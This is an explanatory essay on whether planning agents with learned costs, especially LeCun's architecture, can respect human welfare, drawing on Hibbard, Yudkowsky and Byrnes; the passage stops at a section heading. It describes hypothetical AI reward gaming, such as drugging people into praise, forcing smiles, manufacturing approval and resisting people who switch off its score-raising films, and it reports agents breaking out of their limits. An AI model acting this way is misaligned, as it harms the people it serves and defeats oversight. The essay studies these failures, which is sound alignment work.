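# Can a Planning Agent with a Learned Cost Be Made to Respect Human Welfare?

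## The planning agent and the question about it

A planning agent is a machine that predicts the outcomes of different courses of action and starts on the one whose predicted outcome scores best. Chess programs work this way, as do the controllers in many chemical plants, which simulate the plant before they change a valve. People wrote the scoring rules for both by hand, which was possible because aims like checkmate or a tank at the right temperature are easy to state. Newer planning agents learn to predict from video and other recordings, and some researchers propose that such agents learn part of their scoring rule as well.

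An agent of this kind might one day work in homes and hospitals, where its aim would be much harder to state. It would have to treat people well, and nobody has fully written down what that involves. Whether it could treat people well without a full definition depends on where concern for them might enter the system and where it might be lost.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, proposed the most debated design in a position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). He maintains that agents built along these lines would be safe.

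### How the agent chooses

The agent has four parts. Perception turns camera images and other sensor readings into an estimate of the current state of the world, stored as a long list of numbers. The world model takes a state and a possible action and predicts the next state. The cost takes a state and returns one number, which the agent tries to keep low. Many researchers use reward instead, which is cost with the sign reversed. The planner tries out sequences of actions inside the world model, adds up the costs of the states they lead to, and looks for the sequence with the lowest total.

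Predictions get worse the further ahead they reach, so the planner stops after a fixed number of steps, the horizon. What happens after that still matters, and for this reason the cost has two parts. The intrinsic cost is fixed. The designers set it, and it scores a state as good or bad for the agent at that moment. The critic is trained: it estimates, from the agent's past experience, how much intrinsic cost lies ahead of a given state. With a horizon of T steps, the planner chooses

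$$a_0^*,\dots,a_{T-1}^* = \arg\min_{a_0,\dots,a_{T-1}} \left[\, \sum_{t=1}^{T} IC(\hat{s}_t) + V(\hat{s}_T) \right], \qquad \hat{s}_{t+1} = \mathrm{Pred}(\hat{s}_t, a_t)$$

Here, a is an action, ŝ a predicted state, Pred the world model, IC the intrinsic cost and V the critic's estimate. "Arg min" means "the actions that make the expression in brackets smallest".

Suppose a resident named Vera has asked a care robot for a glass of water. The robot's intrinsic cost has only three terms: one for battery use, one for hard contact with anything, and a large one for complaints from residents. Its planning horizon is three steps, too short to reach the moment when Vera either drinks or complains. The numbers might look like this.

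| Plan | Intrinsic cost over three steps | Critic's estimate at the horizon | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay put | 0 + 0 + 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Go straight, knocking a chair | 1 + 4 + 1 | 1 | 7 |
| Go round the chair | 1 + 1 + 2 | 1 | 5 |

The robot goes round the chair. Without the critic it would have stayed put, since doing so has zero cost within three steps. The critic's 9 comes from experience on earlier days, when a complaint tended to follow an unanswered request. After the first step the robot looks again and the planner repeats the search from the new state, so the plan can change if Vera gets up.

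The robot brings Vera water only to avoid the cost of an expected complaint. No number in the table represents her thirst, so a resident who could neither ask nor complain might go thirsty in front of this robot without the cost rising.

### LeCun's version

LeCun keeps these parts and adds others. His formula differs slightly from the one above because it adds the critic's output at every predicted step. The total for a plan is the sum of C(s) over the predicted states, where C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s). TC ("trainable cost") is his symbol for the critic. The difference matters little for the present question, because in both formulas a fixed cost and a learned cost together determine which plan the agent chooses.

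Each half is itself a weighted sum of smaller terms:

$$IC(s) = \sum_{i} u_i\, IC_i(s), \qquad TC(s) = \sum_{j} v_j\, TC_j(s)$$

Each term in the intrinsic cost gives the agent a drive. For a robot, LeCun suggests terms for external force overloads, dangerous heat and low energy reserves, along with curiosity and a few social drives, some of which respond to human joy and pain. He insists that neither learning nor outside modification be able to change this cost, to prevent "an uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors".

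The critic, by contrast, keeps changing. The agent stores the states it encounters or imagines, along with the intrinsic cost of each. In the simplest scheme, the critic later retrieves a stored state and the intrinsic cost recorded a time δ after it, then adjusts itself to reduce the squared difference between its prediction and that cost, ‖IC(s<sub>τ+δ</sub>) − TC(s<sub>τ</sub>)‖².

A further module, the configurator, sets the agent up for each task, partly by adjusting the weights u and v. The intrinsic cost is therefore "immutable" only in the sense that its terms are fixed. Their weights can change, and as the formula stands, a weight of zero would remove a term's effect. If the agent's concern for people came entirely from one of those terms, the strength of that concern at any time would depend on the configurator.

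The configurator also primes perception to extract what the task requires. A robot set up to carry glasses might represent Vera only as an obstacle of a certain width. Her wince would then be missing from the state, so even a well-designed cost term could not score it.

The agent can also act without using the cost. Planning is slow, so LeCun has the agent train a reactive policy, a direct mapping from states to actions, to copy the planner's choices. He compares it to what the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called System 1, which is fast, automatic thinking. The policy would carry over whatever consideration for people the planner showed in the training cases. In a case unlike those, it would still produce an action, but without using the cost or the world model to choose it.

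### What LeCun claims for it

The slides of LeCun's 2024 Harvard lecture, *Objective-Driven AI*, promise systems that learn, reason and plan "yet are steerable and safe". He explained what that safety would rest on in August 2025, after Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of neural networks, had urged researchers to give machines something like a mother's instinct towards her child. LeCun replied on LinkedIn that this was a simplified version of his own view. TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are vital* quotes his proposal to "hardwire the architecture of AI systems" so that they can only work towards objectives that people give them, within guardrails. According to TechSpot, he thinks two guardrails are imperative, "submission to humans" and empathy, with many simpler rules beneath them, such as not running people over.

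LeCun was drawing a comparison with instincts. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* reports his point that evolution hard-wired parents to protect their offspring and that, as a side effect, people also look after helpless animals of other species. Some coverage, including Telecomlive's *Meta's chief AI scientist Yann LeCun agrees with 'Godfather of AI'* (2025), said Hinton wanted both empathy and submission. In The Decoder's fuller account, however, Hinton argues that attempts to keep machines permanently subservient will fail. So both men want AI to care about people, but they disagree about making it obedient.

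Submission and empathy can also conflict within one machine. If Vera has fallen and is in pain but orders the robot to go away, a robot with both drives needs some weight or rule to decide whether to obey her or help her. Whoever sets that weight or rule makes a judgment about what people are owed.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, grants that the architecture might lead to kind and controllable AI. But he argues in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that this requires first solving a hard problem with the intrinsic cost. It is easy to include a term labeled "empathy" in that cost, but someone still has to write the function behind it, which must take a list of numbers describing a predicted state and return a lower value when people are faring well.

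LeCun has since left Meta after twelve years to found AMI Labs (Advanced Machine Intelligence), which is developing world models. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) puts its seed round at a reported $1 billion. The company lists "controllable and safe" among the properties of the systems it means to build. LeCun, its executive chairman, expects people to stay in charge even of machines that outdo them at individual problems. In *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a published conversation with James Manyika of Google, he says "we will still be their boss".

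By October 2026 he was dismissing the opposite view outright. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reports his reaction to a series of incidents in which AI agents had acted outside their limits, including a break-in at the AI company Hugging Face. He said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and blamed the leaky enclosures their operators had put them in. According to 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, he called an AI takeover science fiction in Seoul on 12 October and said that, with proper safety standards, AI is safer to develop than a jet aircraft. 金融界's *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型* (2026), a Chinese report of his remarks there, reports that he also said better system architecture and safety engineering can control the risks.

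His comments on the incidents concern containment and bear only loosely on what an intrinsic cost should include. If anything, the remark about agents doing as they were asked is a reason to examine the cost closely, because a planner that minimises a badly chosen cost is also doing what its designers asked.

### What such planners can do now

Researchers have built and tested parts of this design, mainly the world model and the planner. The standard example is V-JEPA 2, a system from LeCun's former laboratory at Meta. JEPA stands for joint-embedding predictive architecture. The model predicts a compressed representation of the upcoming scene and leaves out unpredictable details, such as the position of each leaf on a tree. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, trained an encoder, the part that produces these representations, on more than a million hours of internet video.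 They then froze it and trained a world model on less than 62 hours of robot arm recordings, without giving the model any information about what task the arm was attempting or whether it succeeded.

To set a task, they supplied a photograph of the finished result. The cost of a plan was

$$\mathcal{E}(a_{1:T}) = \lVert P(a_{1:T};\, s, z) - z_g \rVert_1$$

that is, the distance between the representation that the world model P predicts after the actions, starting from the arm's position s and the current view z, and the representation z<sub>g</sub> of the photograph. Engineers wrote the distance formula by hand, but it measures distance in a learned space, so this cost is already partly learned.

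In a timed comparison, the planner looked one step ahead and took 16 seconds per action. At each step it drew 800 candidate actions, kept the best, drew new ones around them and repeated this ten times. Assran and colleagues tested the system in two laboratories that were absent from the training data, with ten trials per task in each. The arm reached its target position every time. It grasped a cup in 65 per cent of trials and a box in 25 per cent, and it picked up and placed the cup in 80 per cent and the box in 65 per cent. Pick-and-place required two extra photographs of intermediate stages, and the team tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked.

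Planning has since become faster and more flexible. *Planning as Likelihood Evaluation* (2026) describes a planner for a small arm that takes 1.2 seconds per planning call. It scores plans with a learned energy, a cost that can come from either a photograph or a typed instruction. Across five tasks, it completed 85 of 100 trials from a photograph, against 60 for a baseline that used distance between representations, and 94 from the typed instruction alone. In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) gave a much larger model just one photograph of the end state. It succeeded in 67 per cent of grasps, 50 per cent of lifts and 27 per cent of pick-and-place trials. The pick-and-place result doesn't show a decline from V-JEPA 2, because V-JEPA 2 was also given intermediate photographs.

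Longer tasks remain difficult. In *Recursive Self-Models for Efficient and Long-Horizon JEPA Planning* (2026), a fine-tuned V-JEPA 2 planner succeeded in 24 of 120 trials, while a new method, after practice on the robot, succeeded in 64. One of the six tasks was to open a drawer with a cup in the way. The V-JEPA 2 planner mostly stalled and succeeded in 3 of 20 trials, while the new method moved the cup aside first and succeeded in 12.

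None of these results is evidence about concern for people, because the costs measure progress towards a photograph or an instruction and contain no separate term for anyone's welfare. The world models would also need to improve. Zholus and colleagues found in simulation that, as they spent more computation on training, abilities appeared in a rough order, starting with moving the arm, followed by moving while holding an object, getting round a fixed obstacle, and pushing things about. They did not test the ability to predict people.

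V-JEPA 2 has a little of that ability. When it is shown kitchen video that stops one second before a person's next action, its five best guesses include the right action about 40 per cent of the time, averaged over types of action. It does worse at longer intervals. It would need to do more than this to predict whether someone who is about to wash the sink will be glad that a robot washed it first.

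### What it would mean for Vera to do well

Even if the world model were good enough, the cost would still have to pick out the outcomes in which people do well, and philosophers disagree about what doing well is. Some hold that a life goes well only to the extent that it contains pleasure and lacks suffering. Others hold that a person does well when she gets what she wants, or what she would want if she were informed and had thought it over, whether or not getting it feels good. A third group holds that certain goods, such as friendship, knowledge and health, improve a person's life even when she neither enjoys nor wants them.

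Suppose the robot can bring Vera one of three drinks this evening. Warm milk with a mild sedative, which her doctor allows, would leave her drowsy and blissfully content. She asks for strong coffee, because she wants to sit up alone writing down the number plates of passing cars, a project she has cared about for thirty years though it makes her tense and cross. A pot of tea for two would take her to the common room, where an old friend she finds dull and would rather avoid is waiting. The milk is best for her on the felt-experience account, the coffee on the preference account, and the tea on a list that ranks friendship high. These accounts would still disagree even if the world model predicted all three evenings perfectly.

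The case had to be contrived because the accounts agree on most ordinary matters. Scalding Vera or leaving her thirsty, for example, is bad on all of them. An engineer could reasonably hope to design a cost around what the accounts agree on and leave the rest to philosophers. How well that works depends partly on how extensively the planner searches. A planner that compares a few everyday plans will mostly stay where the accounts agree. One that searches an enormous range of plans for the lowest cost is more likely to choose something extreme, such as permanent pleasant sedation, on which the accounts disagree.

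Even if we settled what welfare is, we would still need to distinguish promoting it from respecting the person. Promoting someone's welfare means bringing about more of it, while respecting her means accepting limits on how one may treat her, even for her own good. One may not deceive her, force her, or take over decisions that are hers to make. A robot that slips the sedative into Vera's coffee may promote her welfare on the felt-experience account, but it does not respect her.

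Promotion fits easily into the planning formula as one more term in the sum, but respect is harder to fit. Terms in a sum trade off against each other, so a large enough benefit would outweigh a small deception, and many people think respect rules out that kind of trade. Respect also depends on how a state came about. Vera looks much the same asleep whether she chose to take the sedative or the robot gave it to her secretly. LeCun's cost takes a state as its input, so it can distinguish these cases only if the state carries some record of the past. LeCun notes that a state may contain information about the actions the agent has taken or planned, which would help if it included whether Vera knew. The alternative is to bar deceptive plans before the search begins, which requires someone to define deception.

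### Three readings of the question

"Without explicit value specification" can mean several things. On the weakest reading, designers may write many things by hand, but not a theory of the good, that is, a statement of what welfare is and how different goods trade off. The care robot with its term for complaints and LeCun's list of drives both fit this reading. It gives some reason for optimism, since parents raise considerate children without a theory of welfare, although children are born with a good deal already built in, as LeCun's comparison with instinct implies.

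A stricter reading also rules out a hand-coded cost. The scores then have to come from data, perhaps from people's ratings of outcomes or from observing experts and inferring their goals. LeCun mentions the latter as a way of producing part of a critic. His architecture as a whole doesn't meet this stricter standard, because engineers hard-wire the intrinsic cost and the critic is mainly trained to predict it. In a mixed design, engineers could train a network to recognise distress in faces, freeze it, and install it as a term in the intrinsic cost. Nobody would have to write a formula for distress, but people would still choose the training examples and decide that distress counts as bad.

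The strictest reading excludes all normative input, so no one supplies ratings or examples or decides that one outcome is better than another. It is hard to see how a planner could meet this condition. A world model trained on a million hours of video may represent a great deal about what pleases and hurts people, but it only predicts outcomes, and the planner needs a cost to prefer one outcome to another. Even V-JEPA 2, which learned without task labels or rewards, needs a person to supply the photograph of what should happen. A sufficiently intelligent agent might discover for itself what is good, but this planner would act on the discovery only if its cost already favoured doing so.

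The answer may therefore be yes on the weakest reading of the question and no on the strictest. LeCun needs a yes only on the weakest reading, because he would have engineers write the drives.

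## A fixed cost that reads human feelings

The simplest way to give a planner a social drive is to put a frozen detector of human joy and pain into the intrinsic cost. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, had much the same idea two decades before LeCun's paper. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) sought an alternative to rules like Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. He thought rules are always ambiguous somewhere, and he disliked the prospect of "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes".

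His plan was to have fairly simple machines learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire the result into more intelligent machines as their source of reward. These machines would also learn to predict people's future happiness, and perhaps their health and wealth, and the predictions would count towards the reward.

Hibbard foresaw some of the ways this could go wrong. A machine that maximised average happiness might gain from the deaths of unhappy people, so he rejected a single average. His model was a mother who values each child and puts her energy where it is needed. He also thought it risky to reward a machine for being with people, because they sometimes want to be left alone. He suggested rewarding it when people want its company. LeCun's list of possible drives, written 21 years later, includes seeking the company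 of humans.

### Tiny smiling faces

In a book chapter on AI risk, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, used Hibbard's column as an example of technical failure. He asked whether a network trained on smiling people would also accept a tiny picture of a smiley, and whether a powerful machine built around that network would tile the galaxy with molecular smileys. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) called the scenario contradictory because it assumes a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but unable to tell a smiley from a human face.

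In Yudkowsky's *Magical Categories* (2008), the answer is that Hibbard had confused telling two images apart with classifying them. The first is easy, because the pixels differ. Classifying a new image as the trainer would have wished is much harder, because nothing in the image says which side of the line it belongs on. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are M = 2<sup>65,536</sup> possible images and 2<sup>M</sup> ways of sorting them into smiles and everything else. Once a trainer has labelled N of the images, each of the others could still go either way, which leaves

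$$2^{M-N}$$

sortings that agree with every label. Even a billion labels barely reduce that number. Which sorting the network settles on depends on its inductive bias, the built-in tendency of a learning method to prefer some generalisations to others.

Yudkowsky illustrates this with a possibly invented story whose source he could never trace. Researchers trained a network on 100 photographs to spot camouflaged tanks, and it classified another 100 correctly. In the Pentagon's own tests it did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, and the network had learned to recognise the weather.

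Hibbard (2006), in an email to the SL4 mailing list, replied that people also learn from limited examples and still agree about what counts as human. He argued that a machine rewarded for classifying as people do would come to agree with them if it was intelligent enough. His argument is stronger on smileys, since a trainer who has thought of them can label some as non-smiles, and even simple networks can learn that difference. But a consensus covers only the cases that people have considered. Yudkowsky's example is Terri Schiavo, an American woman whose life support was the subject of a long legal fight. Pictures of the living and the dead from ancient Greece could not settle whether switching it off was murder, because nobody in ancient Greece was on life support. A machine that can invent new technology will produce many such cases that its trainers have never labelled.

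He also argues that the design could fail even if the network classified smiles exactly as Hibbard would. While the machine is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing people, so the design seems to work. Once the machine is powerful enough, it can wire people's faces into permanent smiles. The network would correctly classify these as human smiles, but they would no longer be a sign that anyone was happy.

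### From smiles to satisfaction

By then Hibbard had given up the hard-wiring. Yudkowsky (2006), in an earlier email to the same list, quotes the design that replaced it in 2004. One learning process recognises people and their happiness, and earns reward when people agree with its judgments. A second learns how to act, and earns reward when the first reports happiness. This would let the recognition of happiness keep up as the world changed. Yudkowsky saw no relevant difference between the two designs. He argued that a machine could manufacture agreement as easily as smiles, and that by the time it could, human frowns would be too few to correct it.

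The mailing list also discussed what the machine should recognise. Hibbard proposed several safeguards. The machine would score a dead person as maximally unhappy, so it would gain nothing by killing miserable people, and it would give unhappiness more weight than happiness. Robin Lee Powell, another member, objected that the machine could find the pleasure centres in people's brains and leave them switched on. Hibbard (2006) replied that the target should be long-term life satisfaction, which we recognise in people who are active and have love, meaningful work and good conversation. Someone with permanently stimulated pleasure centres would not qualify.

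That reply shifts the target from felt experience towards a list of goods. Powell cared instead about what people say they want, which is closer to the preference account. Hibbard answered that the machine would take people's words into account because they are part of how people express their emotions. But treating someone's words as evidence of her mood is different from doing what she asks.

Hibbard later found a more basic fault. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) concedes that the machine would maximise its reward by modifying people to make them easier to satisfy. Better recognition of human feelings would not prevent this, because the modified people might really be satisfied. He still thought the smiley argument was mistaken, but he called it moot because he had now found the true error.

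After Hibbard retracted the idea, David Silver, who worked on the Go program AlphaGo at DeepMind, suggested something similar on the company's podcast. He said a system meant to support human well-being could read people's "distress signals and their happiness signals" and change course when it caused distress. He added that getting this right would take an enormous amount of research. Byrnes (2025), in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, objected, much as Hibbard had to his own proposal, that such a system could score higher by forcing or modifying people to give happier signals.

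### LeCun's drives, spelled out

LeCun's paper describes the agent's social drives in a few phrases. The cost is low when the agent interacts with people, sees joy in those nearby or receives praise, and high when people are in pain. The paper doesn't explain how to compute any of this, so Byrnes proposed his own procedure in 2023, noting that LeCun might have had something else in mind.

Engineers first let the robot do anything at all, even flail about at random, and record what its cameras and microphones pick up. They pay people to rate the video frames from 1 to 10 on five questions, which the table below lists. A weighted average combines the ratings q into one score,

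$$S = w_1q_1 + w_2q_2 + w_3q_3 + w_4q_4 - w_5q_5$$

where the fifth question, about pain, counts against the total. The engineers then train a network to predict S for any frame, freeze it, and add its output to the intrinsic cost with the sign reversed, next to the terms for battery, damage and curiosity.

Byrnes tests the result on an extreme case in which the machine straps people into beds and keeps them on morphine and heroin drips until, delirious, they praise and thank it for keeping the drugs flowing. The table compares his ratings for this case with invented ratings for Vera on the evening when she sits up alone with strong coffee and her number plates, tense and cross, while the robot waits in another room. Byrnes rates pain at zero, which is below the minimum of his own scale. Each of the five weights is one fifth.

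| Question | Drugged ward | Vera at her window | What the answer tracks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Am I interacting with humans? | 10 | 1 | The robot's activity, and at most companionship, an item on some lists of goods |
| Are nearby humans experiencing joy? | 10 | 2 | Felt experience |
| Am I in the company of humans? | 10 | 1 | The robot's location |
| Is a human praising me right now? | 10 | 1 | Satisfied preferences, if the praise is sincere |
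| Is a human in pain right now? | 0 | 1 | Felt experience |
| **Score** | **8** | **0.8** | |

Adjusting the weights would not help. The ward gets the best possible rating on every question, so it ranks first for any positive weights. New questions might help, such as whether the people agreed to be there, but a rater often couldn't answer them from a single frame.

What is wrong with the ward depends on the account of welfare. On the felt-experience account, a life goes well when it feels good, so the score may be about right if the bliss is real and lasting. On the preference account, much depends on whether what counts is what people wanted when they entered the ward or what they want as grateful patients. The ward is wrong on any account that lists knowledge, friendship and health as parts of welfare, and on any view that forbids drugging people against their will. *AI Alignment and Human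 Reward*, a conference poster, offers a useful test: a set of values is a good target only if a life that scored highly on it would be good for the person living it. Byrnes's five questions pass this test only on the felt-experience account, and only when the detector identifies joy correctly.

One reader of Byrnes's essay argued that many people who think welfare is pleasure or satisfied preference ought to consider the ward an improvement on ordinary life. Byrnes answered that he had picked the ward as an example, not a forecast, from a nearly endless supply of odd cases in which the detector gives unwanted results. Even a hedonist has no reason to trust the machine, because the next odd case might score just as well and contain no joy. A high score also doesn't prove that the machine would build the ward, since that depends on what its critic has learned as well.

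### Pixels or internal states

Some of those odd cases involve no people. A detector trained on video frames may give a film of a happy crowd about the same score as a real crowd. Byrnes imagines a machine that plays such films to itself and then learns to edit them, because certain changes in texture raise the score further. If people tried to switch the films off, they would be getting in the way of a low cost.

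Another reader pointed out that LeCun's intrinsic cost receives states rather than raw video. This should help with films. To predict well, a world model has to represent the difference between a real crowd and a filmed one, because only the real crowd will step aside when the robot approaches. Byrnes accepts that the detector might make fewer mistakes on states, but he sees no reason why the mistakes would disappear.

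The states are then hard to label. People can judge from a frame whether someone is in pain, but nobody can read the numbers in a state, which also reflect how the machine is representing the scene. In Byrnes's example, a person is physically comfortable but mentally distressed, and the right label for the state may depend on which of those facts the machine is representing at that moment.

Engineers could partly solve this by storing each state with the frame it came from and giving it the frame's rating. But the rater sees only the frame. If Vera is smiling to be polite, and the state contains evidence of this from her behaviour earlier in the day, the rating will teach the detector to treat a polite smile as joy. And when the planner considers a plan it hasn't carried out, it has a predicted state but no frame to show a rater.

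The states also change their meaning while the detector stays fixed, because LeCun wants the world model to keep learning and the intrinsic cost never to change. A simplified state might have only two numbers, the first high when someone winces and the second high when the room is bright. The frozen detector calculates the cost by multiplying the first number by ten. When Vera winces in a dim room, the state is (0.9, 0.1) and the cost is 9. Suppose the two numbers then swap places as the agent learns more. Its predictions are as accurate as before, because nothing in the training rewards keeping the numbers in a particular order. The same wince now produces (0.1, 0.9) and a cost of 1, while a bright room in which nobody is suffering has a cost of 9. In a real system, the drift would be more gradual and spread over thousands of numbers, which would make it harder to notice.

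Also freezing perception, as V-JEPA 2 does, would prevent this, because a detector attached to a frozen encoder would keep its meaning. But perception could then no longer form new concepts, and an agent meant to work for decades in a changing world would probably need some.

The engineers could instead retrain the detector periodically on fresh labels. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (Byrnes, 2026) describes the choice as a dilemma. If the updates continue, new technology will eventually create situations where the labels no longer match what the designers meant, and an agent that pursues the labels will exploit the gap. If the updates stop, the old lessons lose their meaning as the agent's understanding of the world changes. Byrnes's earlier *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025) considers a compromise in which only some updates are restricted.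 This makes it harder for the agent to game its reward, but it also makes the agent's eventual goals depend more on the order of its experiences.

Byrnes dislikes both freezing the detector and continuing to update it, but leans towards updating because people already live with the risk it brings. Hibbard reached a similar view in 2004. This view is hard to reconcile with LeCun's requirement that the cost be immutable, because a detector can keep its original code and still stop reading human feelings accurately.

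Roman Leventov, who commented on drafts of the 2023 essay, would slow the world model's learning. He sees the difference between a fixed part and a learning part as a matter of how fast each changes. If the agent's most abstract representations hardly changed over five years, engineers could revise the detectors to keep up with them, and the public would have time to get used to the machine. He also suggests separate networks that translate states into text for raters to read, though he doesn't know how to train them alongside the critic. Slowing the world model's learning would deal with the drift, but the agent would also be slow to acquire the kind of abstract knowledge that LeCun hopes it will learn.

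### Possible repairs

Readers of Byrnes's essay proposed several other repairs. One was to feed the detector from a network that has already learned to predict video, whose internal representations should capture a good deal about how people behave. A simple classifier could then learn to recognise feelings from a modest number of labelled clips. This should make the detector better at telling a sculpture from a face, but it would not help with the ward, where the detector is already correct. Byrnes had assumed that engineers would do this anyway, as it is standard practice.

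Peter McCluskey suggested a network that predicts what a typical person would feel in a given situation. He imagined training a model on text and videos of human body language, then asking it to rate the feeling on a scale. Byrnes replied that a model trained only to predict the next frame can't answer questions, so it would need further training on examples of the right answers. With that step added, the proposal handles the wired faces, because a model that understands people would predict agony behind a forced smile. But it gives the wrong answer for the ward if the model is asked what the patients feel, because they feel bliss.

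The ward scores badly if different people are asked to judge it. One reader proposed predicting how people today would judge the outcome if they were properly informed about it, including any violation of consent along the way. The prediction would be of their judgment before the machine has acted and without coercion or manipulation. Most people would reject the ward on those terms. This also avoids the fault that Hibbard found in 2012, because changing people later doesn't change what they would have said beforehand. But someone has to specify what counts as manipulation and as being properly informed, and a machine bound to today's judgments might hold back moral progress. The reader conceded that risk, and also that it would be difficult to make a machine pursue such a target even if it understood the target. Byrnes agreed that it is easy to improve on LeCun's phrases, but he has yet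 to see a version that gives strong reason to expect a safe machine.

Leventov's main change to the architecture concerns the balance between drives. He adds a module, the "altruism controller", which keeps statistics on how much the social terms and the self-serving ones, such as energy and resources, contribute to the choice of plans. He gives no formula, but the quantity it monitors might be

$$\rho = \frac{\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{social}} |u_i\, IC_i|}{\sum_{i} |u_i\, IC_i|}$$

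the share of a plan's weighted cost that comes from social terms. When the robot is working out how to move its arm, a low share is normal, because saving power matters most there. A low share in its plan for the whole day would be unusual, and the controller would respond by making the agent plan again at a higher level or by having the configurator set it up afresh. It would therefore notice if the configurator had turned the weight of a social drive down to zero.

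Leventov would also train parts of the critic to judge whether a plan shows a sound grasp of ethics, psychology and other disciplines. Byrnes replied that he had no idea what code would do this, even if only one person's opinions counted. Leventov grants that the controller could fail or that the robot could tamper with it. Even a working controller depends on the social terms for its information. The drugged-ward plan scores so well on joy and praise that ρ would be very high, and the controller would let the plan through.

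## How planning exploits errors in what was learned

Byrnes devised the drugged ward example to expose a flaw in a learned cost. A planner can come across such flaws on its own. A plan may have the lowest predicted cost because it is good or because the prediction is too low. The more plans the planner compares, the more likely it is to choose one because of a large prediction error.

Decision analysts know this effect from choices between investments. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that people who choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to turn out worse than estimated, even if their estimates are right on average. The chosen option's estimate is more often too high than too low, because overestimating an option makes it more likely to be chosen.

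### How large the effect is

Suppose the care robot has n plans for bringing Vera her water. All are equally good, but each predicted cost contains an independent random error that follows a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with average 0 and standard deviation 1). The planner will pick the plan with the most flattering error. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give a formula for the average size of the largest of n such errors:

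$$m(n) \approx \left(0.2069\,\ln(\ln n) + 0.942\right)^4$$

When a planner chooses among 10 plans, the chosen plan looks better than it is by about 1.5 standard deviations. The figure is 3.2 with 1,000 plans and 4.9 with a million. The formula gives 3.8 for V-JEPA 2's planner, which scored 8,000 candidates for each action. The real figure would be lower, because similar candidates have similar errors.

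The effect shrinks when the options differ a lot. Smith and Winkler simulated a choice between three options with evenly spaced true values. The expected disappointment is 0.85 standard deviations when the options are equally good, and 0.54 when each is one standard deviation better than the next. When the gap is three standard deviations, it falls to 0.07, and the best option is chosen 98 per cent of the time. These figures come from Smith and Winkler's correction (2007), since their original paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of a mistake in the simulation.

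A planner usually faces many plans of varying quality. Let X be how much better than average a plan really is, and Z the error in its score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out what to expect of a plan that appears to be better than average by an amount a. If X and Z are independent and normal with average zero, then

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid X+Z=a] = a\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

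Error accounts for the rest of the apparent advantage, a share of Var(Z)/(Var(X)+Var(Z)). That share is half if quality and error vary equally, and four fifths if the error has twice the standard deviation of the quality. The table gives the average result of picking the best-looking plan, in standard deviations of the error.

| Plans compared | All equally good: apparent advantage | Real advantage | Quality varies as much as error: apparent advantage | Real advantage |
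|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 0 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 0 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 0 | 6.9 | 3.4 |

Under these assumptions, a wider search leads to a plan that falls further short of its predicted value, but is still better than the plan a narrower search would find. The optimizer's curse alone is therefore no reason to fear a powerful planner.

Smith and Winkler propose shrinking each estimate towards the value expected beforehand. If all the errors have the same variance, this changes the planner's expectations but not its ranking of the plans. The ranking can change if unfamiliar plans have larger error variances. Suppose true quality has variance 1. A familiar plan is estimated to be 2 better than average, with an error variance of 0.25, and an unfamiliar one 3 better, with an error variance of 4. Shrinking reduces the familiar plan's estimate to 2 × 1/1.25 = 1.6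 and the unfamiliar plan's to 3 × 1/5 = 0.6, so the planner now chooses the familiar one. The method is difficult to apply because it requires knowing how large the errors are for plans that nobody has tried.

### When the errors have heavy tails

Two people with an unusually large combined height are probably both tall, but if two people have an unusually large combined fortune, probably one is very rich and the other has ordinary wealth. This is because height has light tails, meaning that extreme values are vanishingly rare, while wealth has heavy tails. Formally, a quantity has a heavy tail if the chance that it exceeds x shrinks more slowly than any exponential e<sup>−tx</sup> with t above zero.

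*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyzes a score made up of true value and an independent error. Suppose an agent accepts only plans that score above a threshold, and the threshold keeps rising. If the error has light tails and true value has no upper limit, the average true value of the accepted plans also grows without limit. If the error has sufficiently heavier tails than the true value, that average falls back to what it would have been with no selection, because almost every extremely high score is then due to an extremely large error.

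The "catastrophe" in the title is that the benefit disappears. The accepted plans are no worse than random ones on average, because the error is independent of the value. The error is not independent in the drugged ward, where the drugs that raise the score also do the damage.

Kwa and colleagues sampled scores from reward models, which are networks trained on human preferences to rate text, to find out which kind of tail occurs in practice. The scores of 16,000 ordinary generated passages looked light-tailed. They also fed random text to two models, and one gave an ambiguous result. This is mildly reassuring, but they measured the spread of the scores and had to infer the spread of the errors. A score with a fixed maximum, such as Byrnes's average of ratings from 1 to 10, can't have a heavy tail in the strict sense, but it still misleads if the worst plans reach the maximum.

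### Scores that rise while the real aim suffers

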